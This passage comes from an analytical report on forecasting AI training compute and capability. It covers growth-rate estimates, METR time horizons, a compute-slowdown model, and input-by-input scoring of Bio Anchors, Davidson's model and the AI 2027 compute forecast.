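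For the frontier, a central estimate of 3× a year (0.48 OOMs) is defensible, with a range from 1.5× to 10×. This estimate agrees with the large language-model dataset, with Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress, and with the 3× that Epoch AI reports from a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The small experiments support the lower end of the range. Ho's guess, which includes post-training, supports the upper end, and a forecaster including reasoning training could reasonably start from 6× instead. For catch-up, 10× a year with a range from 3× to 60× fits the evidence better. These ranges are judgements, because no single study's interval covers the disagreement about what to measure.

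The choice of current rate matters more here than reversion. Over ten years, 3× a year adds 4.8 OOMs. If the rate instead falls towards 1.7× a year with a half-life of four years, it adds 3.5, so reversion removes 1.3 OOMs. Without reversion, the low end of the range (1.5× a year) adds 1.8 OOMs and the high end (10× a year) adds 10.

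## Combining the inputs into a forecast of compute and capability

The five-year forecast below, for the largest training runs, illustrates the method and is not a prediction. Spending on a run initially grows 3.5× a year (0.54 OOMs), and this growth rate reverts to 1.05×, a little faster than the world economy usually grows after inflation. Price-performance keeps improving 1.49× a year (0.17 OOMs). Training time is not a separate input because spending already covers it.

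Only spending reverts. With a half-life of two years, the decay formula gives this path:

| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in physical compute | OOMs of physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9× | 4.3× | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.2× | 3.2× | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.7× | 2.6× | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.5× | 2.2× | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.4× | 2.0× | 0.30 |

Spending growth is below 3.5× even in the first year because the gap starts closing immediately. Better chips provide about a quarter of the growth in physical compute in year 1 and more than half in year 5.

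Algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year (0.48 OOMs), the central estimate for the frontier. Over five years, the totals in OOMs are as follows (some columns are off by 0.1 because of rounding):

| Input | No reversion | Half-life of 4 years | Half-life of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Price-performance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Physical compute** | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
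| **Effective compute** | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

In dollars, the spending row means that if a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor in five years costs $22 billion with the two-year half-life, $72 billion with the four-year half-life and $525 billion without reversion. The last figure, for a single run, is more than half of what the world is spending on AI data centres and chips in 2026. The column without reversion is therefore useful mainly for comparison.

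### How the inputs affect one another

The total of 4.6 OOMs assumes that researchers keep finding better methods at the same pace while their budgets level off. That may be too optimistic, because algorithmic progress depends partly on compute.

Suppose instead that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth of physical compute. With the two-year half-life, physical compute grows 2.2 OOMs instead of 3.6, or 62% as much. Algorithmic efficiency then grows 62% of 2.4 OOMs, which is 1.5, and effective compute grows 3.7 OOMs. By the fifth year, algorithms are improving only 1.6× a year. Linking the two inputs lowers final effective compute about eightfold, more than shortening the half-life from four years to two does. If only half of algorithmic progress depends on compute, effective compute grows 4.1 OOMs.

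Better methods also affect spending. They make models more useful, so customers pay more for them and developers can afford larger runs. Spending can also worsen price-performance, as it did in 2026, when a surge in demand for chips raised rental prices.

These links affect the range of a forecast as well as its centre. If two inputs have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is

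√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

In an invented example, physical compute has a standard deviation of 0.6 OOMs and algorithmic efficiency has one of 0.5. The standard deviation of their total is 0.78 OOMs if the two inputs are independent and 1.01 if their correlation is 0.7. If the total is normally distributed, this correlation widens the 90% interval from 2.6 OOMs to 3.3, so the ratio of its top to its bottom rises from about 370 to about 2,200. With the centre held at 4.6 OOMs, the chance of exceeding 6.0 rises from about 4% to 8%.

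A correlation of 0.7 follows from a link slightly weaker than the proportional one, though it may look high. With these standard deviations, each extra OOM of physical compute comes with 0.58 OOMs of algorithmic progress on average, compared with 0.67 (2.4/3.6) in the proportional case.

Errors in estimates of past compute growth and algorithmic progress can be negatively correlated. When researchers infer algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of compute, overestimating compute growth makes them underestimate algorithmic progress by the same amount, and the two errors cancel in the total. A forecaster who takes both rates from one such study can use a narrower range for the current rate of effective compute growth than the two separate ranges suggest. The cancellation doesn't justify a narrower range for future growth, because a financing squeeze could slow both inputs together.

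### Simulation and sensitivity tests

The formula for the standard deviation works when the uncertainties are simple. When growth rates, half-lives and spending limits are all uncertain, simulation is easier. The forecaster draws a value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the forecast's 90% interval.

In 2023, Epoch AI built a simulation of this kind to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Each run drew growth rates for spending and algorithmic efficiency, a rate of gain from specialised chips, and the effective compute that transformative AI would require. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of runs in which effective compute had passed the requirement by then.

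Epoch AI's simulation slowed spending with a ceiling instead of a half-life. If v is the amount that the trend implies and l is the ceiling, spending is

l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

When v is small, this is almost equal to v. When the trend v reaches the ceiling l, spending is 63% of l, and after that it rises slowly towards l. The ceiling was a share of world output, with a median of 0.14%, or about $165 billion at the time. Spending therefore ended up growing as fast as the world economy, much as it does in the illustration, but the date when this happened depended on how much money was left to spend.

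The simulation included one link between inputs. When chips improve quickly, owners replace them sooner, so each chip has less time to earn back its price. Epoch AI assumed a working life of three years if chip speed grew 30% a year and twelve years if it did not grow. But the published specification gives no correlation between spending growth and algorithmic progress. If the two rise and fall together, the resulting range is too narrow.

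A forecaster can add the missing link by drawing correlated random numbers or by calculating algorithmic progress in each run from that run's compute. For the first method, if z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂ has correlation ρ with z₁. The second method takes more work, but it moves the centre of the forecast as well as widening the range, and it rests on an assumption about research, which readers can dispute more easily than a correlation coefficient.

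A sensitivity test shows which assumptions matter most. The simplest version changes one at a time and leaves the others at their central values. Applied to the illustration with a two-year half-life, it gives this ranking:

| Assumption | Low | High | Effective compute, OOMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, growth a year | 1.5× | 10× | 3.1–7.2 | 4.1 |
| Half-life of spending growth | 1 year | 8 years | 4.1–5.5 | 1.4 |
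| Current growth in spending | 2.4× | 4× | 4.2–4.7 | 0.5 |
| Price-performance, growth a year | 1.36× | 1.66× | 4.4–4.8 | 0.4 |
| Long-run growth in spending | 1.02× | 1.2× | 4.6–4.8 | 0.2 |

Algorithmic efficiency is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Its range spans 4.1 OOMs, so the standard deviation of 0.5 used above was far too small for a real forecast. A better estimate of algorithmic progress would narrow the total range a lot, while better data on chip prices would hardly narrow it.

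The ranking is only as reliable as the ranges, which are partly judgements. It also depends on the forecast's length. Over ten years, price-performance overtakes current spending growth in the ranking, because it compounds for the whole decade while the spending boom fades.

Changing one assumption at a time also misses the links between inputs. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, moving the half-life from one year to eight changes the total by 2.3 OOMs instead of 1.4. In a full simulation, the forecaster can account for these links by measuring the correlation between each input's draws and the total. But an input's correlation can partly reflect another input's effect, so both tests are worth running.

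### METR's time-horizon series

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, but most readers want to know what the model will be able to do. The usual link between the two is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures it. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with an automatic check for success. Engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked usable human times and relied on an expert's value instead. Each AI model attempts the tasks repeatedly. METR then fits a curve for the probability p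 that the model succeeds on a task of length t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so the horizon is the task length t at which log₂ t = α/β. Horizons at higher success rates are shorter. For example, if the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, because the odds are four to one at 80% and one to one at 50%.

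METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, it is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The growth rate depends on the starting year:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
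| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

The periods overlap, so the long-run doubling time of about seven months (196 days) already includes the faster recent years.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, connects horizons to compute with two equations. The first says that the time horizon Y is some function of effective compute, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency:

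Y = F(AC)

The other describes research. E is the compute that a developer uses for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants (this β is unrelated to METR's):

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

More experiments speed up progress, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows faster than this ratio can absorb, algorithmic progress accelerates, A catches up, and the growth rate settles. It is constant only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so that

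growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that, at current rates of compute growth, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months, so they ignore the adjustment period.

Next they differentiate the logarithm of Y. The growth of the time horizon equals the growth of C plus the growth of A, multiplied by an elasticity, ε, the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in training compute with unchanged algorithms. If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, both grow at the same rate, and the result is

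growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Time horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The elasticity must then have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The paper estimates ε at about 0.45, so ten times more effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. In the five-year illustration, 6.0 OOMs of effective compute would make it about 500 times longer, which is equivalent to doubling every 6.7 months. This rate is close to METR's long-run trend, even though the two calculations use mostly different data.

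Two straight lines don't show that one causes the other, because the historical charts would look the same if algorithms had improved at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to compute. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year regardless, halving compute growth, in OOMs, would cut horizon growth by only 30%, rather than 50%. The other 20 percentage points come from the assumption that research needs only experiments.

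### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To check whether the elasticity is constant, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker looked at two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in several sizes but share nearly the same methods and data, so differences in horizon within a family should come from compute. The team inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

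They then fitted a line to the logarithms of horizon and training compute. Each combination of model family and test had its own starting level, but all 30 data points shared one slope. After allowing for the different levels, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906) over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest model to make the best use of its compute. The team therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error with a better balance of size and text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

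A curve fits better still, with an R² of 0.972. It bends downwards, so each further tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two model families. The evidence also bears on only half of the theory, because comparing models with the same algorithms can show how compute affects the horizon but not whether a compute slowdown would hold back the search for better algorithms.

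### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

The forecast uses a reconstruction of OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, based on the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates and excluding inference. It multiplies future compute growth by the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. The figures for future compute growth come from OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. After 2030, the forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

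On this path, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays one-month tasks by seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter, so it has more doublings left when the slowdown begins. If the horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards, each doubling still needed in 2028 adds 7 months of delay. A milestone two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

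Diminishing returns lengthen the delays. With the downward-bending curve, AI completes one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two. The forecast is therefore sensitive to a bend inferred from a few large models.

OpenAI's budget has changed since that projection, so anyone repeating it should use newer figures. They should also update the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which is harder.

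### Whether later data fit the theory

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which fits METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the growth rate by three-quarters. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from 5× a year to about 17×. The compute record shows no such increase. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, for example, grew about 3× a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, even with better chips, the company's computing power grew only about 4× a year.

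The paper's first equation allows a different explanation. If compute kept growing 5× a year and the elasticity stayed at 0.45, a four-month doubling time would imply that algorithms improved about 19× a year. The same calculation with a seven-month doubling time gives 2.7×. The paper's estimate, which includes training after pretraining, is 3.5×, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. The 19× figure is within that interval, but it would mean that algorithmic progress accelerated without a matching acceleration in compute, which the paper's second equation rules out except for short adjustments.

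Some of the acceleration may come from the measurement. When METR revised its set of tasks between two versions of the series, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. This revision alone shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Estimates are also very uncertain at the top end, where METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

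Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem when they reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed this easier range between 2023 and 2025, which would have made progress look faster in those years.

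But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the easy stretch can't explain the growth above it. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence for a growth rate, but the pace did not drop once the tasks got harder.

Becker doubts that the acceleration reflects broader ability. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he suggests that developers increasingly train models on the kind of task METR can test, because training and testing both need answers that a computer can check. The acceleration could also be partly due to chance, since the series has only about 20 effective data points, though he accepts that chance becomes a less likely explanation as more data arrive.

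METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this concern by using longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress on some capabilities remains exponential, but models are weaker where success takes judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A forecast calibrated on METR's tasks applies to well-defined software work, and extending it to a whole research job requires a separate assumption.

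### The missing research labour

The theory's most serious omission is research labour. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leave it out of their main model because compute might be what limits progress, and they say the omission rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more hardware.

In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation for algorithmic progress, replacing E with E^(1−a) × L^a, where L is labour and a is its weight. They set a to 0.67 and λ/β to 0.95, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

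AI labour might grow quickly. With the same parameters, if compute growth fell from 5× to 2.2× a year (half as many orders of magnitude), research labour would have to grow about 8.4× a year to offset the slowdown. No company can hire that fast, but AI agents might supply that much extra labour if they become better and more numerous each year. The formula lets labour replace experiments without limit, so 8.4× is too low if researchers run out of compute for testing their ideas.

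Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

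This is the closest thing to a direct test of proportionality, but it compares benchmark scores with training compute, while the theory concerns time horizons and all R&D compute. Faster growth in experimental compute could still have contributed. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

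Becker has since moved away from the long delays forecast in the paper. He notes that AI labour could more than offset a compute slowdown and that some algorithmic progress may not depend on compute. He now expects AI to reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown matters.

By contrast, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could quickly scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, while it used only a small share of their compute. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share, it can't grow much faster than total compute.

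For a forecaster, the choice of current trend matters at least as much as the assumption about compute. The table shows how much longer the time horizon becomes in five years if its growth is fully proportional to compute growth, using physical compute from the illustration:

| Current doubling time | No reversion | Half-life of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 380× | 39× |
| 4 months | 33,000× | 610× |

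A forecast that starts from the four-month trend and assumes a sharp slowdown in compute growth still gives more progress than one that extends the seven-month trend with no slowdown. If AI research labour caused the acceleration, 610× is probably too low, since that labour need not slow down when budgets do. If the acceleration came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, the four-month pace is temporary, and the forecast should move towards 39×.

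## What past forecasts got right and wrong, input by input

A forecast can get a total right because the errors in its inputs cancel. To check for this, divide each input's actual growth factor by the forecast one and take the logarithm. The result is positive if the input grew faster than forecast and negative if it grew more slowly. These errors add up to the error in the total. Here is an invented forecast of yearly growth:

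| Input | Forecast | Actual | Error, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3× | 2× | −0.18 |
| Price-performance | 1.5× | 1.5× | 0 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2× | 3× | +0.18 |
| **Effective compute** | 9× | 9× | 0 |

The total is exactly right, but reusing the forecast would be risky. If spending growth rises to 3× a year while algorithms keep improving 3× a year, effective compute will grow 13.5× a year.

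A growth rate that is off by 0.18 OOMs a year makes a forecast nearly eight times too high or too low after five years. An error in the starting level stays the same size, so the starting level needs to be scored separately from the growth rate.

### Biological Anchors and Davidson's model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra split effective compute into FLOP per dollar, spending on the final training run and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra modeled each input as a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the report's original results as a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that built on the report and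 allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with measured growth rates. The measurements come from Epoch AI by way of John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025. By Alexander's account, both forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3× a year, but it grew 3.0×.

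The error in the total is log(10.7/3.6), or 0.47 OOMs a year. The error in algorithmic efficiency is log(3.0/1.3), or 0.36, which is 77% of the total error. Physical compute accounts for the other 0.11.

But the 3.6× forecast looks like a mistake. It matches Alexander's figure for the measured growth of physical compute, and Crox's update puts the original forecast at only about 2.5×. The settings in Davidson's model support Crox's figure. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computer chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used to train AI grows 55%, so physical compute grows 1.9× a year. Research inputs grow 18% a year plus population growth, and each doubling of them brings 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency grows about 1.25× a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives 2.4×, and slow improvement in hardware can account for the rest of the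 2.5×.

The measured totals also differ, at about 12× for Crox and 10.7× for Alexander. Both use 3× for algorithms, but they estimate physical compute differently. Alexander multiplied separate estimates for spending, chip prices and the length of training runs to get 3.6×, while Crox used Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4× to 5×. The direct estimate is probably the better one, as in Epoch AI's breakdown of training runs.

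The choice of figures changes how much of the error came from algorithms:

| Comparison | Error from algorithms, OOMs a year | Error from physical compute, OOMs a year | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's totals | 0.36 | 0.11 | 77% |
| Crox's totals | 0.38 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Davidson's settings, if physical compute grew 3.6× | 0.38 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Davidson's settings, if physical compute grew 5× | 0.38 | 0.42 | 48% |

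The last row uses Epoch AI's latest estimate for language models since 2020. Algorithms caused about half of the error or more in every row, but physical compute was a minor source of error only under Alexander's totals.

These shares also depend on how fast algorithms improved, which is much less certain than how fast physical compute grew. If the true rate was 2× a year, as some of the small-scale experiments suggest, the error from algorithms falls to 0.20, and its share in the last row falls to one third.

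Alexander also says that Cotra and Davidson ignored the growing length of training runs. This seems unfair to Cotra, at least, because she forecast the cost of a whole run and the price of each FLOP. A longer run would have appeared in her forecast as higher spending.

The change in a forecast's arrival date is a poor measure of how much each input contributed to the error. If transformative AI needs 12 OOMs more effective compute than the largest models had in 2020, roughly the distance Alexander gives for Bio Anchors, it would take 32 years at the growth rates in Davidson's settings. Correcting only algorithmic efficiency, to 3.0× a year, cuts this to 16 years. Correcting only physical compute, to 3.6× a year, cuts it to 18, and correcting both cuts it to 12. Either correction alone removes most of the delay, so either input could appear to be the main source of the error. Alexander argues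 that getting algorithms right would have been nearly enough. That is true in this example, but it is almost as true of physical compute.

### Why the algorithmic input was too low

Cotra based her estimate mainly on the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study. She had not closely examined Grace's older study of six fields, but someone who knew it told her its results fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months.

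She then assumed slower progress than these results showed, for two reasons. First, the researchers had been working on narrow problems with clear tests, so they could improve the result directly. Nobody had built transformative AI, so improvements to it would have to carry over from other tasks. Second, transformative AI might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra settled on a halving time of two to three years, or 1.41× to 1.26× a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and that many readers would want to change it.

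Cotra's adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error. Lowering the ImageNet study's rate from 1.7× a year to 1.3× reduced her forecast by 0.11 OOMs a year. Without that adjustment, her forecast would still have been too low by 0.25 OOMs a year, the gap between the study's 1.7× and the 3.0× that Alexander uses.

Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task. This may be part of the reason, but Mertens and colleagues found only somewhat faster progress on hard mathematics than on a broad knowledge test. Better training data and methods that work best at large scale probably also mattered, and a study of small image classifiers could not have shown the effect of either.

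In 2020, it was reasonable for Cotra to worry that developers would have to make progress indirectly, by working on other tasks. This mattered less than she expected, perhaps because general language models became products themselves, which let developers work directly on improving them at many things at once.

Some critics noticed the weak input early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued mainly that Bio Anchors depended on Moore's law continuing, but added that its algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had focused on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, adjusted the model and got earlier dates. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed halving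 times for compute prices and algorithmic requirements, which were uncertain and could change. By December 2023 he considered even his aggressive forecast too slow, and his own median was 2030 or earlier.

Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. This would have worked only if her range had included much faster progress than the studies she cited had found. Over ten years, halving times of 36 and 13 months give gains of 1.0 and 2.8 OOMs, while growth of 3× a year gives 4.8. She would have needed to justify the wider range on the grounds that there were only two studies and neither was about large language models.

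The ceiling on this input may also be a problem. Cotra capped total algorithmic improvement at 1 to 5 OOMs, depending on the scenario. At 3× a year, algorithms would pass the lowest ceiling in about two years and the highest in ten and a half.

Cotra did much better on hardware prices, which she considered perhaps the least informed part of her model. She expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years, or 1.32× a year. Epoch AI's estimates include 1.35× a year over a longer period and 1.49× since 2023, so her error was between 0.01 and 0.05 OOMs a year. To support her forecast, she had listed specific sources of improvement that multiplied to 144-fold over about twenty years:

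| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chip makers spreading research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Larger-scale production and more specialised chips | 2 |

That is 1.28× a year, slightly below the rate she used. It is too early to tell whether she was right for the reasons she gave, because some of these savings depend on chip designs changing more slowly, and Nvidia has kept releasing new generations.

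### The compute that transformative AI requires

To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster needs both growth rates and an estimate of how much effective compute it requires. Nobody can score that estimate until transformative AI exists.

Alexander reports that Crox's update, using Epoch AI's numbers, moved Davidson's date to 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and that change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for slower growth and other uncertainties.

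The new requirement is 3.7 OOMs lower, but it rests on a guess, so not all of the shift is a correction from measured data. Crox assumed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes 6 OOMs.

Cotra handled this uncertainty by averaging the requirements from several biological comparisons. Some versions assumed AI would need to learn tasks lasting seconds, and others tasks lasting years. Alexander thinks the versions he checked were probably all wrong by at least a factor of ten. But he finds that the high and low guesses roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. He is unsure whether the averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

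Errors in the estimated compute requirement matter less when effective compute grows quickly. If effective compute grows 2.4× a year, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by 2.6 years. At 10.7× a year, the same error moves the date by one year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that the split itself would be incomplete, because he expected a new kind of AI whose advantage nobody could express as a multiplier on compute. Alexander sees no such change so far. He notes that time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when models started to use more computation while answering, but he considers the speedup too small to explain an error of decades.

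### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) contains the hardware projections for the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean split growth in the world's AI compute into chip efficiency, which he expected to rise 1.35× a year, and chip production, which he expected to rise 1.65× a year, for a combined growth of about 2.25× a year. He also expected the leading developer's share of the total to grow 1.5× a year, so its compute would grow about 3.4× a year.

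Dean measured efficiency as performance per unit of chip area, and production as total area. This avoids counting larger chips twice. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 but also 2.4 times as large, so efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.5 over three years, or 1.35 a year.

To forecast chip production, Dean looked for the step that would run short first. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's most advanced production lines, so there was plenty of room to make more. The likely bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the fast memory itself. Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5× in 2024 but were planning for only about 1.6× a year. Dean expected them to beat their plans and reach 2×, then divided that by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

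This gave a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's first count, published in January 2026, was more than 15 million. Epoch AI's later figure for chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 20 million, and Dean's forecast for that date was only about 10% lower.

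Scoring the starting level separately makes the result less impressive. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled during 2025, which implies that it started the year at about 6.7 million:

| Item | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates | Error, OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million | −0.11 |
| Growth in 2025 | 2.1× | 3× | +0.15 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | +0.05 |

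The errors do not add exactly because of rounding. Dean started too high and expected too little growth, so the errors mostly cancelled. If he had started from 6.7 million with the same growth rate, he would have forecast 14 million.

Dean's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents for 2026 is probably too low, though that depends on whether "available" means sold or working. The stock grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. If it also grows 2.6× over calendar 2026, chip makers will have sold a total of 52 million H100-equivalents by December. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were working at the end of 2025, and the same growth would bring that to 42 million, very close to the forecast.

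Errors also partly cancelled in Dean's forecast for the leading developer's compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in 2025, compared with Dean's forecast of 3.4×. The world stock grew faster than he expected, an error of +0.12 OOMs, but OpenAI's share grew only 1.33× instead of 1.5×, an error of −0.05 OOMs. His forecast for OpenAI was therefore off by 0.07 OOMs. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and growth of 3.4× would have taken it to about 1.6 million a year later, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million.

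Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, and Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion, an error of about +0.22 OOMs. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things. Still, spending has exceeded the forecast by more than the stock of chips probably will. This suggests that either compute has been more expensive than Dean expected or companies are paying for buildings and power well before the chips arrive.

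A forecast should also beat a simple alternative. By Dean's figures, the stock grew from 4 million to 8.5 million in 2024. Assuming the same growth rate for 2025 would have given 18 million, which is what he forecast. His analysis of packaging and memory may still be useful for later years, but it did not improve the forecast for 2025.

### The longer record of share-return forecasts

Forecasts of share returns can be tested over a much longer period. *Estimating Long-Term Expected Returns* (Ma, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasts of S&P 500 returns with the assumption that future returns will equal the historical average. The data begin in 1872 and the forecasts in 1891. Each forecast uses only data available to investors at the time.

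Their building-block model adds the dividend yield, average past dividend growth and a predicted change in valuation. The predicted change comes from a regression on a version of the P/E ratio that averages earnings over ten years and includes reinvested dividends. The regression estimates how strongly returns have responded to high or low valuations in the past, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that valuation fully reverts to its average.

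The table gives the reduction in mean squared error for ten-year forecasts, compared with using the historical average. A negative number means the model did worse.

| Model | 1891–2020 | 1955–2020 | 1988–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield and growth | 3% | −6% | −5% |
| Valuation only | 20% | 30% | −10% |
| All three components | 31% | 48% | 24% |

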